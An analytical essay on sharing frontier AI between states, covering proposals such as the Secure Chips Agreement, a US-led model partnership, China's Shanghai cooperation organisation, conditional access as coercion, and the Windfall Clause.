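Dennis and colleagues describe a geopolitical motive for sharing AI, in addition to two that concern the recipients, economic growth and self-determination. A state that produces AI may share it to get something in return, such as support for safety standards, help enforcing export controls or larger markets for its companies. Sharing for this reason can work even between rivals. For example, the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions because a collision in orbit would endanger its own satellites.

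The same report lists five difficulties, and events since its publication in 2025 have changed how serious some of them look:

- **Sharing may be redundant**, because markets spread the benefits anyway. Cheap Chinese models have made this more plausible for everyday uses, but not for restricted models such as Mythos 5.
- **It may be intractable**, because companies and governments would have to pay for it. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid.
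- **It may increase risks**, either by helping people who want to misuse AI or by adding competitors who cut corners on safety.
- **Geopolitics may get in the way.** States are least willing to share AI when it matters most to their power.
- **Powerful states may use it for coercion**, for example by letting a country become dependent on a model and then threatening to withdraw it.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, which Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) published at Oxford, addresses the risks by defining benefit sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". It combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. On this view, a country that protects a model from theft is meeting a condition of safe sharing and owes the producer no further favour in return.

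Other proposals are more openly a trade. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would develop or acquire advanced AI and give members access to it. Countries could earn membership by agreeing to stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A country that refused the military limits could be denied access, even though those limits have little to do with whether its hospitals can use a model safely.

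### A US-led partnership with two routes to a model

Belfield gives the most detailed version of the trade, in two connected proposals. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries that produce advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them would export large quantities only to countries with approved safety rules for frontier AI. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would help write the standards and check compliance. Governments would track chips through a registry, and auditors could inspect the largest data centres.

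The other proposal is a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would pay for frontier models together. Belfield expects the cost of building the computing clusters to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The clusters would be in the United States, and members could use the resulting model by two routes:

- **Direct API access:** open to users in every member state.
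- **A licensed operator:** the partnership transfers the weights securely to a company or public agency in each member state. The operator can adapt the model and sell API access to it at home.

Belfield compares the licensed route to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to power stations abroad. The fuel is too weak for a bomb, and inspectors check that nobody diverts it. The comparison helps explain the division of labour, but it is misleading about inspection. Inspectors can detect stolen uranium by weighing what remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. They would have to watch the operator's computers and staff instead, which is harder and more intrusive.

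Model weights also differ from fuel in a way that favours the member. A power station uses up its fuel and needs more, but an operator can run the same weights for years.

| Bargain | What the supplier gives | What the recipient gives | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Peaceful nuclear technology | A promise not to acquire nuclear weapons | IAEA | The IAEA can report the breach to the UN Security Council |
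| Nagoya Protocol | Genetic resources | A share of the benefits | National authorities | Legal action under national law or the contract |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips | Safety rules and tracking of chips | International AI Agency | No large chip exports until the country complies |
| US-led partnership | API access or licensed weights | Money, chips, energy or expertise | The agency, with American security services guarding the clusters | Probably loss of access or of the next model |

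The threat to stop chip exports is strong because chips go out of date quickly, so a country can't protect itself for long by stockpiling them. Belfield also describes chips that would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a digital certificate from another party. Such chips would deter smuggling. They could also leave a country that had bought a data centre outright dependent on someone abroad to keep it running.

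These penalties apply to recipients that break their promises, and the proposals include much less about suppliers that break theirs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty to limit the computing power used for AI, would require members to "collaborate in good-faith" on distributing AI's benefits globally. The NPT's disarmament promise has the same weakness, since a state can negotiate in good faith for decades without giving up any weapons.

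ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper addressed to the G7, comes closer to a remedy. It proposes binding access rights, along with continuity clauses that would oblige a supplier to keep a service running. A supplier could make such a promise more credible by depositing the weights of an older, well-tested model with a neutral country, which would release them to members if the service stopped.

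Allies would have little formal power in Belfield's partnership. He thinks the United States would probably consult them but make the decisions itself, and that unhappy members could leave. The threat to leave would be serious from the Netherlands, which has the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, but empty from a member that supplies only money. Malawi would not be a member, and Belfield does not examine what poorer countries could bargain for, leaving that to later research.

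However, these proposals would also require American companies to submit their largest training runs to safety checks, while the NPT does not oblige the five nuclear powers to accept inspections.

### The price of restraint

A country gains from giving up its own frontier AI programme if the access it can expect in return is worth more. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on developing a frontier model, with a 20 percent chance of gains worth $100 billion. The programme's expected value is 0.2 × $100 billion − $10 billion = $10 billion. A producer state offers access worth $15 billion in return for giving up the programme. If a broken promise would leave the government with nothing, it should accept only if it thinks the producer is at least 67 percent likely to keep its word (10/15).

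If the programme had a 12 percent chance of success, it would be worth only $2 billion, and the government should accept the offer even if it thought the promise had a 14 percent chance of holding. On this reckoning, Malawi should accept almost any offer, but the producer has no reason to make one because Malawi has no such programme to give up.

A bargain over restraint rewards countries for the trouble they could cause rather than according to what they need. It can even reward a country for starting a programme just to trade it away. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil if it froze its nuclear weapons programme. The deal collapsed within a decade, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

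The kind of access also matters. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology intensifies a race, because a country that was too far behind to compete now has a chance. In the example above, if the shared technology raised the government's chance of success from 12 to 20 percent, its own programme would be worth $10 billion instead of $2 billion, and it would be more tempted to take the access and build its own model anyway. API access to a finished model raises this risk less than sharing chips or training methods does, but some risk remains because of distillation.

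### Rival offers from Washington, Beijing, the UN and Delhi

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a political version of the bargain in an October 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would keep a clear lead in AI, partly by denying chips to its adversaries, and use that lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. He hoped that even the coalition's rivals would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete.

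At a private lunch with G7 leaders on 17 June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum for testing models. Canada welcomed the proposed coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments. The timing was awkward because the American order against Anthropic's two best models had come only five days earlier.

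China made a competing offer that day. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026), which contrasts China's cheap or free models with the G7's talks about restricted access. A month later, 29 countries signed the agreement to found the organisation in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

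Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but the organisation was still settling its leadership and rules, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports that the launch came with an offer of 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries. If the 37 members shared these equally, each would get about 135, which could matter a great deal to a small country but very little to Indonesia or Brazil.

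The organisation is independent of the United Nations. This is a little surprising, because *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report by a mostly Chinese group of experts, had called for a system centred on the UN. But an organisation based in Shanghai gives China more influence than the General Assembly does, much as a US-led coalition would suit the United States.

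The UN has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 along with a scientific panel. Its first meetings were scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its main advantage is that every country has a seat. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven major AI agreements and initiatives made outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the Dialogue could negotiate benefit sharing, but warn that the UN often moves too slowly for AI. The UN also has no models or chips to share. In September 2025, the White House's science adviser told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

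India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in its series to take place in the Global South. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues that the summit showed how these countries' needs could be at the centre of the agenda, and calls for linking its results to the UN's work. Before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) had proposed that India share computing power, models and data in many languages with partner countries. The first hub for this sharing could use India's PARAM supercomputers, which India developed because the United States limited sales of Cray supercomputers.

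| Offer | What it asks of other countries | What it had delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition | Support for rules made under American leadership | Canada's backing, but apparently no founding agreement |
| China's cooperation organisation | Membership | A founding agreement with 37 members and an offer of 5,000 training places |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nothing beyond taking part | A forum open to every country and a scientific panel, but no fund, models or chips |
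| India's summit | Nothing beyond taking part | A declaration, but no binding commitment to supply models or chips |

None of these offers has yet given a non-leading country a guaranteed right to use a frontier model. The access countries have gained since June came from companies' own decisions, open-weight releases and deals with individual governments.

### Whether conditional access is coercion

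In a 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick argued that a threat, unlike an offer, makes people worse off for refusing than they would otherwise have been. Suppose the United States tells Malawi that it can use a restricted cybersecurity model if it lets inspectors check that nobody steals the model. This is an offer, because Malawi is no worse off than before if it refuses. If the United States says that Malawi's clinics will lose a model they have used for two years unless Malawi votes with the United States at the UN, this is a threat.

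But "otherwise" can mean what would usually happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some extra task. This is an offer compared with the usual beating but a threat compared with how the owner ought to act, and "threat" seems the better description.

Whether conditional access is coercive depends partly on what the producing country owes others. The moral arguments for sharing AI support a guaranteed minimum much more strongly than equal shares. If these arguments are right, a country that withholds the minimum to win concessions is making a threat, even if the other country never had access before, while one that sets conditions on access above the minimum is making an offer.

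In defending the Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield concedes that critics may call it as unfair as the NPT, but replies that American export controls exist anyway and that the agreement would at least give countries a way out of them. The agreement looks generous only if the controls were justified. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state could restrict technology that would have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. The American rule of January 2025, which doubled the chip cap for governments that gave suitable assurances, would have worked in a similar way, whether or not that was the intention.

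Even a genuine offer can be unfair if the weaker side has no other source. A boat owner who demands everything a drowning swimmer owns in return for rescue is offering an unfair deal, even though it leaves both better off. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer suggested judging such deals by the terms a competitive market would produce. For AI, the test is whether a country would still accept a condition on access if someone else offered an equally good model.

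| Condition of access | Does it reduce the danger from sharing? | Would a country with another supplier accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the weights and report any theft | Yes | Probably, since it needs good security anyway |
| Let inspectors count advanced chips | Yes | Perhaps, if the supplier's own data centres face the same checks |
| Do not train a frontier model | Partly, but it also protects the supplier's lead | Only for a large return |
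| Use only this supplier's cloud | Hardly | Probably not |
| Support the supplier at the UN | No | Probably not |

Competition between the United States and China helps countries seeking access to AI, because a government that can turn to one has less reason to accept bad terms from the other. Exclusivity is therefore the most worrying condition. A country that agrees to deal with only one supplier gives up that protection and will be in a weaker position when the agreement comes up for renewal.

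A state that owes clinics a minimum, decent level of access can't trade it to their government for votes, just as a person who owes money can't demand a favour for repaying it. Benefits above that minimum are different because nobody has to provide them. If a company may refuse to share them at all, then arguably it can hardly be worse for it to share them on harsh terms that the other side accepts.

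Producers may still insist on conditions that make the sharing safe, such as security against theft. A duty to help a hospital does not include a duty to help whoever robs it, so a donor who asks the hospital to lock its doors is not demanding something in return for the help.

In a bargain between states, also unlike one between a boat owner and a swimmer, the people who suffer from a refusal are often not the people who refused. If Malawi's government hid a data centre from inspectors, cutting off the clinics' API would punish patients. A fairer agreement would respond by stopping exports of the chips needed for frontier training and leave the clinics' service alone. That penalty would be somewhat weaker, but a government willing to let its patients suffer might not have given in to the harsher one either.

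The practical argument for trading access for restraint is that appeals to duty have achieved little, as the record on foreign aid shows, and that a clinic benefits from a model whatever the supplier's motive. But a supplier that shares for strategic reasons will choose strategically useful partners, and may stop sharing when its strategy changes. Giving countries a minimum level of access without political conditions, and bargaining only over the rest, would be safer.

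### Sharing money instead of models

Producer states could also share the profits from AI, which would not give anyone a copy of a dangerous model. Dennis and colleagues point out that money is more flexible than access, because a country can spend it on AI or on something it needs more. A government could still use the money to buy chips, but ordinary export rules can deal with that security problem.

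The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause of 2019, under which AI companies would promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. The threshold is a fraction of the world's economic output. For example, a company might pledge a fifth of its profits above 1 percent of world output. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion, far more profit than any company has ever made in a year. If the company made a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe a fifth of the $800 billion above the threshold, or $160 billion.

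That is about $20 each if divided equally among 8.2 billion people. Malawi would get about $410 million a year, enough to rent a 64-chip cluster for Kimi K3 more than 360 times over. If the money went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $229, more than a third of the average income in Malawi.

A company might agree to make this promise early, when such profits are unlikely and it gives up little, but the promise may not last once they become likely. OpenAI originally limited its investors' returns and assigned anything above the limit to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit instead received a stake of about a quarter of the company. Dennis and colleagues suggest making such pledges legally binding from the start, though directors may then have to defend them to shareholders.

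Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend the money on aid, but voters who resist the 0.7 percent target may resist this too. Alternatively, an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. It would pay out most when AI companies were doing best, which might also be when AI was replacing the most workers. The fund would need money to buy the shares, which would lose value if the companies failed, but it would not have to wait for a trillion-dollar profit or rely on a company's goodwill.

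With cash, a ministry could buy its own chips, hire engineers and run an open-weight model, which would give it much more independence than most ministries have now. But it could not buy a restricted model that nobody is willing to sell.
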